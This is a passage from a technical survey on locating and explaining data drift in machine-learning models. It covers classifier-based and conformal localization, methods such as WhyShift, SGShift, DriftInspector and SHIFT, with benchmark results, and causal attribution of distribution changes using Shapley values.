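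A trained classifier can place its borders where the change is. In the mail example, a decision tree would first split on the number of links, because that puts 500 old and 350 new messages on one side and 500 old and 650 new ones on the other. It would then split each side by length. It would find a border at 30% of the length scale without first cutting at 50%, and it would not have to split on irrelevant features.

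The danger is overfitting. A large enough tree can keep splitting until each leaf contains messages from only one window. Every message then appears to have an informativity of 1 bit, even if nothing changed. Model-based localization guards against this with a permutation test, which has four steps:

1. Train the classifier and calculate the informativity of each point.
2. Shuffle the window labels at random, so that any relation between data and time disappears.
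3. Retrain the classifier on the shuffled labels and calculate the informativity again.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times. A point's p-value is the share of repetitions in which its informativity was at least as high as with the real labels.

The oversized tree also reaches 1 bit on shuffled labels, so all its p-values are 1. The test prevents false alarms here, but the tree also cannot find real drift. Cross-validation, which compares models on held-out data, can help choose a better tree size.

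Again, testing every point separately produces many false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, about 70 of the 1,400 unaffected messages would look affected. A Bonferroni correction for 2,000 points lowers the threshold to 0.000025, and a permutation test needs about 40,000 repetitions to produce a p-value that small. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and random forests, a formula for the distribution without drift can replace the repetitions.

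### Drift segmentation

All the methods so far compare two windows, so their results depend on where the operator divides the data. Suppose an advertising campaign runs in the second and third weeks of a four-week period. If the before window covers the first two weeks and the after window covers the last two, each contains half of the campaign's messages, and comparing them doesn't reveal the change.

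Drift segmentation uses the exact arrival times instead. It divides the input space into segments within which a message's location gives no further information about when it arrived. The campaign's messages would form one segment because they all arrive in the middle of the period, and the ordinary mail would form another. In the four-region example, the three segments are all the long messages, the short ones with few links and the short ones with many links. The operator can then check whether each segment's share of the data stayed constant. The minimal drift locus consists of the segments whose share changed.

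One method builds a decision tree by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the arrival times of the points on the two sides of each possible split, giving priority to splits where these differ most. If ordinary mail arrives evenly over the four weeks and the campaign's messages arrive evenly over the middle two, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is 0.25. The leaves of the tree are the segments. Later work extended the idea to other models that predict the distribution of arrival times, including models that do not divide the space. For those models, a clustering algorithm groups points with similar predictions.

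Segmentation also handles a new kind of message better than localization does. It puts the new messages in one segment and all the old kinds in another, whereas localization doesn't separate them because both belong to the minimal drift locus.

### Why the same data cannot form and test a region

A tree that uses the window labels to choose its regions will find regions where one window dominates even when there is no drift, so a simple count in such a region is not evidence of a change. The analyst can hold out some data and count only those points, but this leaves fewer points for finding the regions. In 2026, Hinder and colleagues identified this trade-off as a main weakness of existing methods. Methods such as kdq-trees and LDD-DIS avoid it by ignoring the window labels when they form groups, but their groups then fit the drift poorly.

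The problem is severe in small samples. Suppose each of two windows has 60 images, five of which are affected. If half the data are set aside for testing, a region that perfectly encloses one window's affected images will contain two or three test images. Even if it contains three, all from the same window, the two-sided p-value is 0.25, so no test could confirm the drift in that region.

Hinder and colleagues propose conformal prediction as a way to reduce this cost. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For this it needs calibration data, which are labelled examples that played no part in training. If the set for a point excludes one of the windows, the point's location must say something about time, so the method counts the point as drifting. The calibration data only have to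 show which scores are unusual, not which regions changed, so a smaller number is enough. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw as many points as there are in the data, at random and with replacement. Some points come up several times, and about 37% do not come up at all.
2. Train a window classifier on the drawn points.
3. For each left-out point and each window, take the classifier's probability for that window. Compare it with the probabilities for the other left-out points that really came from that window, and count how many are equal or lower. Add 1 to this count, and divide by the number of points in the comparison plus 1.
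4. Keep the smallest result as the point's p-value for this round.
5. Repeat the procedure many times and take the median of each point's p-values.

In the mail example, a perfect classifier gives short messages with few links a 20% probability of coming from the after window, the lowest of any region. Only 5% of after-window messages are in this region, so its p-value is about 0.05. Short messages with many links have the lowest probability of coming from the before window, and 10% of that window's messages are in the region, so its p-value is about 0.10. The p-value for long messages is about 0.75, so the method ranks the regions correctly.

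A fixed threshold is less reliable. The p-value of 0.10 for short messages with many links would stay about the same with a million messages, because it reflects how common such messages were in the before window. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore never flag this region, even though counts of 100 old and 250 new messages leave practically no doubt that it changed. Ruling out a window is a stricter requirement than showing that the two windows are not equally likely. The experiments with this method measured only how well it ranked the points, not how it performs with a fixed threshold.

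The conformal method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including neural networks, whereas the usual local tests need a model that sorts the data into groups.

### How accurate are the methods?

The survey's benchmark compared kdq-trees, LDD-DIS and model-based localization using a random forest. The data came from a square that moved along its diagonal, usually with three added noise features. Points in the overlap of the old and new squares counted as unaffected, and all others as affected. Each method received the time of the drift and windows of equal size. The experiments varied the length of the shift, the number of points and the number of noise features. They also rotated the data, so the borders of the changed region no longer ran parallel to the feature axes.

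The kdq-trees scored slightly better than chance in almost all settings, and LDD-DIS rarely reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6. More data helped LDD-DIS a little, but any improvement in the kdq-trees may have been luck. The random forest came close to a perfect score with enough data, but only when the data were not rotated. With windows of 150 points or more, its performance fell sharply once the data were partly rotated and stayed low. Each split in a forest's trees uses a single feature, so the trees need many small steps to follow a slanted border.

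These results come from one artificial dataset, although the survey reports the same ranking for more complex data in the 2022 study. They also depend as much on the choice of a forest as on the model-based approach. In the survey's drift detection experiments, a nearest-neighbour window classifier was the weakest model on the moving square but clearly the best when only a correlation changed. The benchmark did not include drift segmentation.

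The 2026 tests used image datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and NINCO, a collection of photographs. In each run, Hinder and colleagues picked one class of images that appeared throughout, one that appeared only before the drift and one only after it. Each of the two windows had 60 images, and the drift affected 10 of the 120. The Fish-Head dataset was harder. It contained ten classes of photographs, and the only change was the direction a fish, the tench, was facing. For NINCO and Fish-Head, a pretrained network first converted each photograph into a list of numbers.

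The conformal method with a small neural network gave the best results on Fashion-MNIST and NINCO. With decision trees, it beat the permutation test on NINCO but did poorly on Fashion-MNIST. On Fish-Head, the conformal method with decision trees did best, and the permutation test with decision trees beat both the conformal method with a neural network and the random forest. No model was best on all three datasets, and an operator who doesn't know where the drift is can't directly find out which model ranks the points best.

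Fish-Head needed a larger sample, with 98 affected images among 500, even though straight boundaries could separate the left-facing fish, the right-facing fish and the other images in the network's output. The main comparison used 100 rounds. The neural network stopped improving after about 30 rounds, while decision trees were still improving after 300 and reached a median ROC-AUC of about 0.90 with 5,000. At that level, an affected image still ranks below about 40 of the 402 unaffected ones on average.

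For categorical data, the regions are given in advance, which should make localization easier. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* divides the test statistic into contributions from each category. When the windows are the same size, a category's contribution is proportional to its number of points multiplied by its informativity. The method reports every category whose share of the total exceeds a threshold. In the simulation mentioned earlier, with five categories, the reports were exactly correct 61% of the time with 500 points per window and 98% of the time with 5,000.

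At least some of these published results must be wrong. The threshold was 40% and the shares add up to 100%, so at most two categories can exceed it, yet the paper reports an average of 2.4 flagged categories at 500 points and 2.2 at 1,000. The recommended threshold, 2 divided by the number of categories, can also miss a change no matter how much data there is. In the mail example it would be 50%, so the method would report short messages with few links, which contribute 59% of the total, but miss short messages with many links, which contribute 41%.

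### How much data does localization need?

The mail example shows why localization needs more data than detection even when the regions are known. Suppose each window has 100 messages instead of 1,000, in the same proportions. The number of short messages with few links then falls from 20 to 5, and the number with many links rises from 10 to 25. A test of all four regions together gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the drift is clear. Tested separately, the two short-message regions have p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The Bonferroni threshold for four tests is 0.0125, so the analyst would find only the first region, which is half of the locus.

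The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of regions. Suppose an analyst divides the input space into 100 cells and wants an 80% chance of finding a cell where the after window's share has risen from 50% to 60%. With a Bonferroni correction, this takes about 460 points in that cell, or 46,000 across both windows if all cells are equally full. If the share has risen to 80% instead, about 50 points per cell are enough, or 5,000 in total. These figures assume the cells were fixed in advance. If the analyst learns the cells from half the data and tests on the other half, the totals double.

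The number of affected points matters more than the size of the dataset. In the benchmark by Giobergia and colleagues, standard detectors missed drift in subgroups smaller than about 10% of the data. Each batch had 1,000 loan applications, so a 2% subgroup would contribute only 20. If a model that is normally 80% accurate gets all 20 wrong, its overall accuracy falls by 1.6 percentage points, while chance alone makes it vary by about 1.3 points from batch to batch. Someone already monitoring the subgroup would see correct predictions fall from about 16 to zero.

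Finding such a subgroup without knowing it in advance is much harder. One subgroup in the benchmark, about 5% of the data, consisted of applicants who had one of the three lowest education levels, lived in a particular zip code and were between 29 and 77 years old. A decision tree can describe this group exactly, but it has to find the right limits on three features from data in which about 95% of the records did not change. It would also need the loan decisions as an input, because only the approval rule changed. The benchmark tested detectors, not localization methods, so it doesn't show how often a tree would succeed.

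Choosing the right date for the split can reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the mail changed only a quarter of the way through the window after the split. That window would contain about 88 short messages with few links instead of 50, and their informativity would fall from 0.28 to 0.11 bits. The survey recommends first using a reliable drift detector to find the date, collecting as much data as possible and avoiding unnecessary features. An operator with little data can also test a few groups chosen in advance, such as product lines or customer types, although this will miss a change that affects only a small part of a group.

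## For which features and groups did the relation between inputs and labels change?

A window classifier can learn from unlabelled messages because the system records when each one arrived. Locating real drift, a change in P(Y|X), also requires labels from both windows. Even if every message is labelled, each arrives once and gets one label, so nobody observes how an old message would be labelled today or how a new one would have been labelled before the change.

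Let μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) be the probabilities that a message with features x is spam in the before and after windows. The difference μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) can't be measured from a single message, because each message falls in only one window. Drug trials have the same problem, since no patient both takes and does not take the drug. Comparing two versions of a model is easier, because an operator can run both on the same input.

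If the same inputs recur, the analyst can compare their label counts from before and after the change. For example, if users marked 2 of 50 copies of a newsletter as spam before the change and 48 of 50 after it, the rule for that newsletter clearly changed. With many features, messages rarely repeat, so the analyst has to pool similar ones into regions. If a region has 50 labelled messages from before the change and 50 from after it, and half are spam, the difference between the two spam rates varies by about 10 percentage points by chance alone.

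Real drift is common in tables of data about people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on census and traffic data from one place or year and tested them on another. The same mathematics applies to drift between two dates, with the training data as the before window. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of datasets, and in 87% of these pairs the team attributed more than half of the fall to real drift. They suspect the reason is missing features, such as local economic conditions, which affect income but are not recorded on a census form. They expect strong real drift to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

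### Comparing one model per window

The same paper describes a method for finding the affected regions, which later work calls WhyShift after the paper's benchmark. It is a plug-in approach: it estimates μ₀ and μ₁ separately and then uses the difference between the estimates. The method has four steps:

1. Train a window classifier on the inputs.
2. Weight each data point by how common similar inputs are in the other window. With windows of equal size, the weight is the predicted probability that the point came from the other window.
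3. Train one model, f₀, on the weighted before data and another, f₁, on the weighted after data.
4. Train a shallow decision tree to predict the gap |f₁(x) − f₀(x)|, and report the leaves where the gap exceeds a chosen threshold.

The weights remove virtual drift from the comparison. In the earlier mail example, 200 short messages with few links came from the before window and 50 from the after window. Each old message gets a weight of 0.2 and each new one a weight of 0.8, so each window contributes a total weight of 40. Inputs that occur in only one window get a weight of zero.

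Liu and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained the model on 20,000 people from California and applied it to Puerto Rico, where they had 4,000 labelled records. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%, and they attributed 89% of the drop to real drift. With boosted trees as the underlying models, the method identified a region of college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. With neural networks, the region again contained college-educated women, but the minimum age was 39 and occupation did not matter.

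The team used the region to identify possible repairs, such as collecting new labels there. Another repair, adding the person's English ability as a feature, reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Much of the apparent change in how education and work relate to income had therefore come from a variable that the model did not receive. Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

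The weakness of the plug-in approach is that the gap between the two models includes the errors of both. Suppose the old model's predictions are typically off by 0.05 and the new model's by 0.12, because the after window has fewer labels. If the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by 0.13. Taking the absolute value makes this worse because positive and negative errors no longer cancel, so the average gap would be about 0.10 even where nothing changed.

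These errors can also lead the decision tree to report the wrong features. Suppose the probability of spam rises gradually with the number of links, and this relation has not changed. A model trained on 10,000 labels may learn the gradual curve, while one trained on 200 learns a single jump at five links. The difference between the two models then depends on the number of links, so the decision tree may report links as part of the change. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) makes this objection to WhyShift. Even if the true change involves only a few features, the difference between two noisy models may involve many.

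### Learning a correction to the old model

Their alternative, SGShift, does not train a second model from scratch. It keeps the old model fixed and learns the smallest correction that makes it fit the new labels:

g(E₁[Y | X = x]) = h₀(x) + φ(x) · δ.

The left side is the expected label in the after window. For a yes-or-no label, the function g converts this probability into log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". On the right, h₀(x) is the old model's prediction on the same scale, φ(x) is the list of features in standardised units, and δ contains one coefficient per feature. A feature with a coefficient of zero played no part in the change. The method chooses δ to minimise

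(1/n) · Σᵢ loss(h₀(xᵢ) + φ(xᵢ) · δ, yᵢ) + λ · Σⱼ |δⱼ|,

where the first sum runs over the n labelled points in the after window. The second term penalises large coefficients and sets weak ones to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features in the correction.

For example, suppose a spam filter gives a newsletter a 5% probability of being spam, a log-odds of about −3. After the company cancels its subscription, the correct probability is 95%, a log-odds of about +3. If we ignore standardisation, a coefficient of about 6 on the feature "comes from this newsletter" corrects the filter's prediction, and every other coefficient can stay at zero.

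The old model can be as complicated as necessary because only the change has to be simple. If the formula is correct and standard technical conditions hold, the squared error of the estimated coefficients is at most proportional to a · log(K)/n, where a is the number of nonzero coefficients and K is the number of candidate features. Going from 500 to 1,000 candidates raises this limit by only 11%. The guarantee applies to the size of the coefficients and does not ensure that the method selects exactly the right features.

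A flaw that the old model always had could look like drift. Suppose the filter has always underestimated the risk of attachments. A correction fitted to the new labels would then give attachments a positive coefficient, although nothing about them changed. SGShift-A therefore adds an absorption term, a second correction ω that applies to both windows. It fits h₀(x) + φ(x) · ω to the old labels and h₀(x) + φ(x) · (ω + δ) to the new ones. It penalises ω less than δ, so whatever a shared correction can explain goes into ω. In the example, attachments would get a coefficient in ω and none in δ. This works only if the flaw is much the same in both windows.

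Unchanged features can also enter the correction by chance, especially when features are correlated or labels are few. SGShift-K controls such errors with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but the algorithm generates them without the labels. A copy can therefore get a large coefficient only by chance.

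The method fits the correction with originals and copies together and computes W for each feature, the absolute coefficient of the original minus that of its copy. For an unchanged feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of features with W below −t estimates how many unchanged features have W above t. If 20 features have W above t and one has W below −t, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. The method uses the smallest t that keeps this estimate within the chosen limit. Because of the added 1, a single run with a limit of 10% reports either at least ten features or none.

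Since the copies are random, Lyu and colleagues repeat the procedure and combine the runs in a way that still controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of unchanged features in the reported list. This guarantee holds only if the copies match the features' joint distribution. The knockoff version has no absorption term, so it limits chance findings but doesn't correct for old flaws in the model.

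### How well SGShift finds the changed features

The main benchmark used three hospital datasets with 30 to 64 features: readmissions of diabetes patients, hospitalisations for COVID-19, and treatment costs of seriously ill patients in a study called SUPPORT2. Lyu and colleagues replaced the real labels with the output of a fitted model and changed how randomly selected features affected the labels in the after window, so they knew which features had changed. They trained the "old model" on the artificial labels from the before window. In 12 of the 16 combinations per dataset, the old model was a different type from the model that generated the labels.

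The table gives the ROC-AUC for ranking changed features above unchanged ones in these 12 harder combinations. "Many" means that more than 60% of the features changed. All three alternatives to SGShift train one model per window. "Regression" fits a sparse linear model to the difference between the models' predictions, and SHAP compares how much each feature contributes to each model's predictions.

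| Dataset | Changed features | Regression | WhyShift | SHAP | SGShift | SGShift-A | SGShift-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Few | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| COVID-19 | Few | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SUPPORT2 | Few | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes | Many | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| COVID-19 | Many | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
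| SUPPORT2 | Many | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The knockoff version was best in every row. The absorption term made little difference, and it lowered the score on the COVID-19 data when few features had changed. WhyShift is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it looks for regions, so Lyu and colleagues turned its output into a list of features by taking every feature that its decision tree used. The comparison probably also favours SGShift because the planted changes acted on the scale on which it fits its correction.

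SGShift-K needed relatively few new labels. At a 5% false positive rate, it found more than half of the changed features in the SUPPORT2 data from 100 labelled points and more than 85% from 500. In separate simulations with 500 features and 1,000 points per window, all versions of SGShift kept an average ROC-AUC above 0.8, while the other methods' performance fell sharply.

Even when a procedure ranks features well, its list of changed features may be incomplete. When few features had changed and the procedure had to control false discoveries, at most 5% of the features it reported were wrong on average. But in the 12 harder combinations it found 91% of the changed features in the SUPPORT2 data, 74% in the COVID-19 data and only 21% in the diabetes data. An operator with data like the diabetes data could trust most of the list but could not conclude that the unlisted features were unchanged.

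SGShift assumes the change is sparse, meaning a few features are enough to describe it. When many features changed, its rankings worsened but stayed useful, and the share of false discoveries rose to as much as 15%. Another simulation combined a few large changes with small ones in all the other features. SGShift-K still ranked the large changes highly, with a ROC-AUC above 0.9, possibly because the correction's constant term absorbed the small ones.

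The team tested whether real changes are sparse by counting how many features the correction needed to recover 90% of the lost performance. On the real hospital labels, it needed fewer than a third of the features and sometimes only one. In 87 comparisons between US states on income data, it always needed fewer than half and often fewer than 5%. Lyu and colleagues note that a sparse correction can restore performance even if the underlying change is not sparse. The listed features may also be stand-ins for one the model lacks, such as English ability, because SGShift can only assign the change to recorded features that correlate with it.

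### COVID-19 and lupus

The COVID-19 comparison used 11,268 patients diagnosed before 2022 and 2,219 diagnosed in January 2022, early in the Omicron wave. The models predicted which patients needed hospital care. SGShift-K ranked respiratory failure as the most changed feature for every type of model. Its coefficient was negative, so this diagnosis raised the predicted risk of hospitalisation less in January 2022 than it had earlier. Abnormal breathing also had a negative coefficient. Both results fit the clinical finding that Omicron infects lung cells less effectively than earlier variants.

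Other features on the list are harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues suggest that chronic heart disease and an age of 45 to 64 mattered relatively more once severe lung disease became rarer. They give the same explanation for "primary diagnosis" and "insurance claims", but these features seem to describe how a diagnosis entered the records, so a change in record-keeping could also explain why they mattered more.

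The lupus study compared two populations instead of two dates. It used gene activity in B cells, a type of immune cell, from 149 people of European and 107 of Asian ancestry, some with lupus and some healthy. A model trained on the European group had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on that group and 0.84 on the Asian group. SGShift-K selected six of the 1,000 genes, all with negative coefficients. Earlier research had found that two of these differ in activity between the two ancestries and linked the other four to genetic variants that are common in Europeans and rare in East Asians.

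This makes the six genes plausible, but it is weak evidence of real drift. Gene activity is an input, and it can differ between populations even if its relation to lupus is the same in both. The COVID-19 result has better support because the clinical finding concerns what the infection does to patients. Lyu and colleagues add that their method finds differences in prediction and is not designed to identify biological causes.

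### Tracking accuracy in readable subgroups

An operator can't tell from a list of features which people or cases the change affected. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) introduced DriftInspector, which monitors a model's accuracy in every subgroup that a short description can define, such as women under 36 with private-sector jobs. It finds these groups before deployment by listing all combinations of attribute values that cover at least a minimum share of the training data. With a minimum of 1%, the Adult census dataset has 192,099 such groups. Matrix operations make it practical to monitor them all at once.

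For each subgroup, the method estimates accuracy in each window as μ = (c + 1)/(m + 2), where m is the number of cases and c the number of correct predictions. It then computes

t = |μ₀ − μ₁| / √(v₀ + v₁),

where v₀ and v₁ are the variances of the two estimates. If the model gets 90 of 100 cases right before the change and 60 of 100 after it, t is 5.1. DriftInspector raises an alarm when any subgroup exceeds 5. This threshold is high because there are so many groups. For a single unchanged group, chance would produce such a value about once in 1.7 million tests, which gives an expected 0.1 false alarms across all the groups in Adult.

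Giobergia and colleagues tested DriftInspector by flipping labels in one randomly chosen subgroup of the Adult dataset, a case of real drift. DriftInspector missed 15% of the changes and raised false alarms in 2% of the runs without drift. DDM, a detector that monitors overall accuracy, missed 25% of the changes. In a second test, they blurred the images of one subgroup of portrait photographs, and DriftInspector missed 2% of the changes while DDM missed 12%. Blurring changes the inputs but not the labels, so a subgroup that DriftInspector flags may have undergone virtual drift, real drift or both.

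The method also ranks subgroups by t. Its top ten scored 0.71 on Adult and 0.98 on the photographs, on a scale where 1 means the most heavily affected groups come first. Random rankings scored 0.15 and 0.31. But the lists are repetitive because the groups overlap. In one example with the photographs, the blurred group was defined by four attributes, and the model's accuracy on it fell by 62 percentage points. It ranked only 17th, behind many narrower groups that added attributes such as "oval face". An analyst would have to notice that these entries share the same four attributes.

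### Testing for a large decline before explaining it

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of drift within a subgroup. In its framework, SHIFT, the user sets a minimum group size and a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, to avoid alarms about trivial changes. One test then checks whether virtual drift caused a decline larger than the tolerance in any sufficiently large subgroup, and another does the same for real drift.

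For example, suppose a spam filter's error rate in a subgroup rises from 10% to 25%. If the filter had kept its old error rate on each kind of message, the new mix of messages would have given an error rate of 13%. Virtual drift then accounts for 3 points of the increase and real drift for the other 12. In symbols, with Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) as the expected error at x in the two windows, the change in subgroup A is

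(E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A],

where the first part is due to virtual drift and the second to real drift.

Testing every possible subgroup is infeasible, so SHIFT uses part of the data to find the most suspicious one. For real drift, this is the set of inputs where the estimated error rose by more than the tolerance. SHIFT then uses the rest of the data to test whether performance in that group actually declined. WhyShift also relies on the difference between two estimates, but in SHIFT a badly chosen group mainly makes the test less likely to detect the decline. The test corrects for errors in the estimates and limits false alarms in large samples.

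If SHIFT finds a large decline, it looks for a small set of features that explains the decline. For real drift, each candidate explanation is a simplified change in which the new label probability depends only on the old probability and the features in that set. SHIFT tests each candidate, rejects those that leave a decline larger than the tolerance unexplained in some subgroup, and reports the rest. With little data, the test rejects few candidates, so the list may contain many poor explanations.

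In a simulation with 8,000 points per window and real drift in one subgroup, SHIFT detected the decline in 56% of runs, while two general tests for distribution changes detected it in 26% and 6%. In another simulation, the relation to the label changed for two features, but one change was too small to matter, and SHIFT correctly reported only the other.

Singh and colleagues then applied SHIFT to a model that predicted who had public health insurance. They trained the model on census data from Nebraska and used it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7 percentage points lower. Using the test for real drift, they found a subgroup with a decline of 19.4 points, but this subgroup made up half of the Louisiana data, so they did not locate the drift very precisely. Demographic features could explain the decline. Updating the model only for this subgroup and these features gave a ROC-AUC of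 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining on everything and 0.692 for the original model. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so the targeted update's advantage is uncertain.

In a second case, a model that predicted hospital readmissions lost 6.1 percentage points of accuracy when the team moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. The number of emergency department visits best explained both kinds of drift. A feature that helps explain both may have changed its meaning, and the team found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After the team corrected the extraction, the test for virtual drift no longer showed a significant decline in any subgroup.

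### Inputs that only one window contains

For some inputs, the data cannot show whether the relation changed. Suppose a company opens a web shop and receives its first delivery notices, which users mark as legitimate. The old data contain no delivery notices, so the old rule could have either accepted or rejected them.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual definition of real drift is ambiguous for inputs that could not occur in the before window. For those inputs, the probability P₀(Y|X = x) can take any value without contradicting the old distribution. If delivery notices could not occur in the old mail but make up a fifth of the new mail, and nothing else changed, the average change in label probability over the new mail could be anything from 0 to 0.2, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

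Chen and Xia compare nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They use optimal transport, which pairs the points of two distributions to minimize the total distance between partners. A small additional term makes the pairing unique. They then define real drift as the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs. This quantity is always well defined, and together with a measure of virtual drift it gives an upper limit on the model's error on the new data. In a test on 120 enzyme families, the estimated limit broadly followed the actual error. On a harder image task it was much too high, although it moved in the same direction as the error.

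The new definition, however, can indicate drift even when the rule relating inputs to labels is the same. Suppose messages with more than five links are spam in both windows, but all old messages have four links and all new ones have six. Every pair then has different labels, so the measure is at its maximum. Noisy labels also inflate the estimate. If a random 10% of messages are spam in both windows, 18% of pairs will have different labels by chance. The measure is therefore better suited to estimating how badly a model might perform than to finding where a rule changed.

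The other methods handle one-sided inputs differently. WhyShift gives them a weight of zero, so its results don't cover them. SGShift and SHIFT apply models of the old data to inputs unlike any those models were trained on, and a wrong prediction there can look like real drift. DriftInspector does not monitor groups that were too rare in the training data. An analyst can first run a window classifier and set aside the inputs that it assigns to the after window with near certainty. Those inputs can only be described as new, because showing whether the rule for them also changed would require labels for similar inputs from before the change.

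## Which changes are causes, and which of them matter to the model?

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that predicts which customers are about to leave. Suppose it attracts many younger customers, who use its service more often. The distributions of customer age, activity and the model's predictions all change, so a test on each variable would flag all three. But the change in age caused the other two. Customers of any given age are as active as before, and the model works as before. An engineer who starts with the activity data will look for a fault that does not exist.

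### Replacing old mechanisms with new ones

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, separate causes from consequences with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. The arrows must not form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it. If the graph is right and omits no common causes, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

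P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Πⱼ P(Xⱼ | parents of Xⱼ).

Each factor is a causal mechanism. In the example, age has no parents, so its mechanism is P(age), and the mechanism of activity is P(activity | age). The arrival of younger customers changes only P(age). The method assumes that each mechanism can change without the others changing and that the arrows stay the same.

The method finds changed mechanisms by testing whether the window helps predict a variable once the values of its parents are known. The conditional feature tests described earlier use all the other features, including the variable's effects. They can therefore flag a variable even if its own mechanism is unchanged, because one of its effects has started to respond to it differently.

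An analyst may also want to know how much each mechanism contributed to a particular outcome, such as the average of one variable. Suppose X affects Y. Before the change, X averages 1 and Y is on average 2X, so the mean of Y is 2. Afterwards, X averages 2 and Y is on average 3X, so the mean of Y is 6. To divide the rise of 4, the method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and records how far the mean moves. The result depends on the order:

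| Order of replacement | Mean of Y at each step | Due to X | Due to the mechanism of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then the mechanism | 2 → 4 → 6 | 2 | 2 |
| The mechanism, then X | 2 → 3 → 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The change in X alone would add 2, and the change in the mechanism alone would add 1. The remaining 1 arises only because both changed, so it counts entirely toward whichever change comes last.

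The averages in the bottom row are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. For n mechanisms, the Shapley value of mechanism j is

φⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)],

where v(T) is the change in the outcome when the mechanisms in the set T are new and the others are old. The sum runs over all sets T that do not contain j, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of T come before j. Shapley values always add up to the total change, and a mechanism that makes no difference in any combination gets zero. Two mechanisms that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares. Together with a rule for adding outcomes, these properties allow no other way of dividing the total. A Shapley value can be negative if a change pushed the outcome the other way. An exact calculation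 needs all 2ⁿ combinations, about a million for 20 mechanisms, so larger graphs require approximations.

The division also depends on the quantity the analyst chooses. Budhathoki and colleagues measure the change in the whole joint distribution with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums one term per mechanism, so the order does not matter. If X and the noise in Y are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, X contributes 0.5 to the divergence and the mechanism of Y contributes 2.5. X accounts for 63% of the rise in the mean of Y but only 17% of the change in the joint distribution.

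In practice, the analyst has to estimate the mechanisms from data. Budhathoki and colleagues simulated a variable with up to four independent causes, where each changed mechanism contributed between 1 and 5 to the variable's mean. With 500 samples and linear regression, which suited these data, the combined error of the estimated contributions averaged 0.29. Boosted trees, which assume less about the relation, were less accurate, even with more data.

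The paper's case study compares men and women instead of two dates. It uses US census data from 1994 and a graph in which education affects occupation and both affect the chance of earning more than $50,000. Almost all of the income difference came from the mechanism of occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education worked in different jobs. Education and the mechanism of income contributed almost nothing. However, the graph has only three variables, and the researchers used background knowledge to choose the directions of its arrows.

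### Should every order count?

Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, object to averaging over all orders, although two of them also worked on the 2021 paper. They study changes in an online marketplace's revenue, which equals the average price times the number of units sold. Suppose the price rises from 10 to 12 and sales fall from 100 to 90, as the old relation between price and sales predicts. Revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,080. A decomposition common in business attributes +200 to the price and −120 to sales. A causal method attributes the whole rise of 80 to the price, because buyers responded to the price as they always had.

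When both mechanisms change, Zhou and colleagues use only the order that replaces causes before effects. In the example with X and Y, this gives 2 to each instead of 2.5 and 1.5. They argue that the other orders are causally impossible. This is debatable, because the approach assumes that mechanisms can change independently. For example, buyers could become more sensitive to prices before any price changes.

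In simulations where both mechanisms changed, the cause-first method came closest to the true contributions. But Zhou and colleagues had defined those contributions by the cause-first order, so the result does not show that this order is right. The practical advantages are clearer. Their system, which covers more than 130 business metrics, took 1.6 seconds for one comparison, about 400 times faster than the Shapley method. With only 30 observations per period, the Shapley method failed to find the right causes even when it had the correct graph.

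### Which mechanisms raised the model's error?

Some changes in the data do not affect a given model. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies the replacement procedure to the model's average error. v(T) is then the rise in error when the mechanisms in T are new and the others are old.

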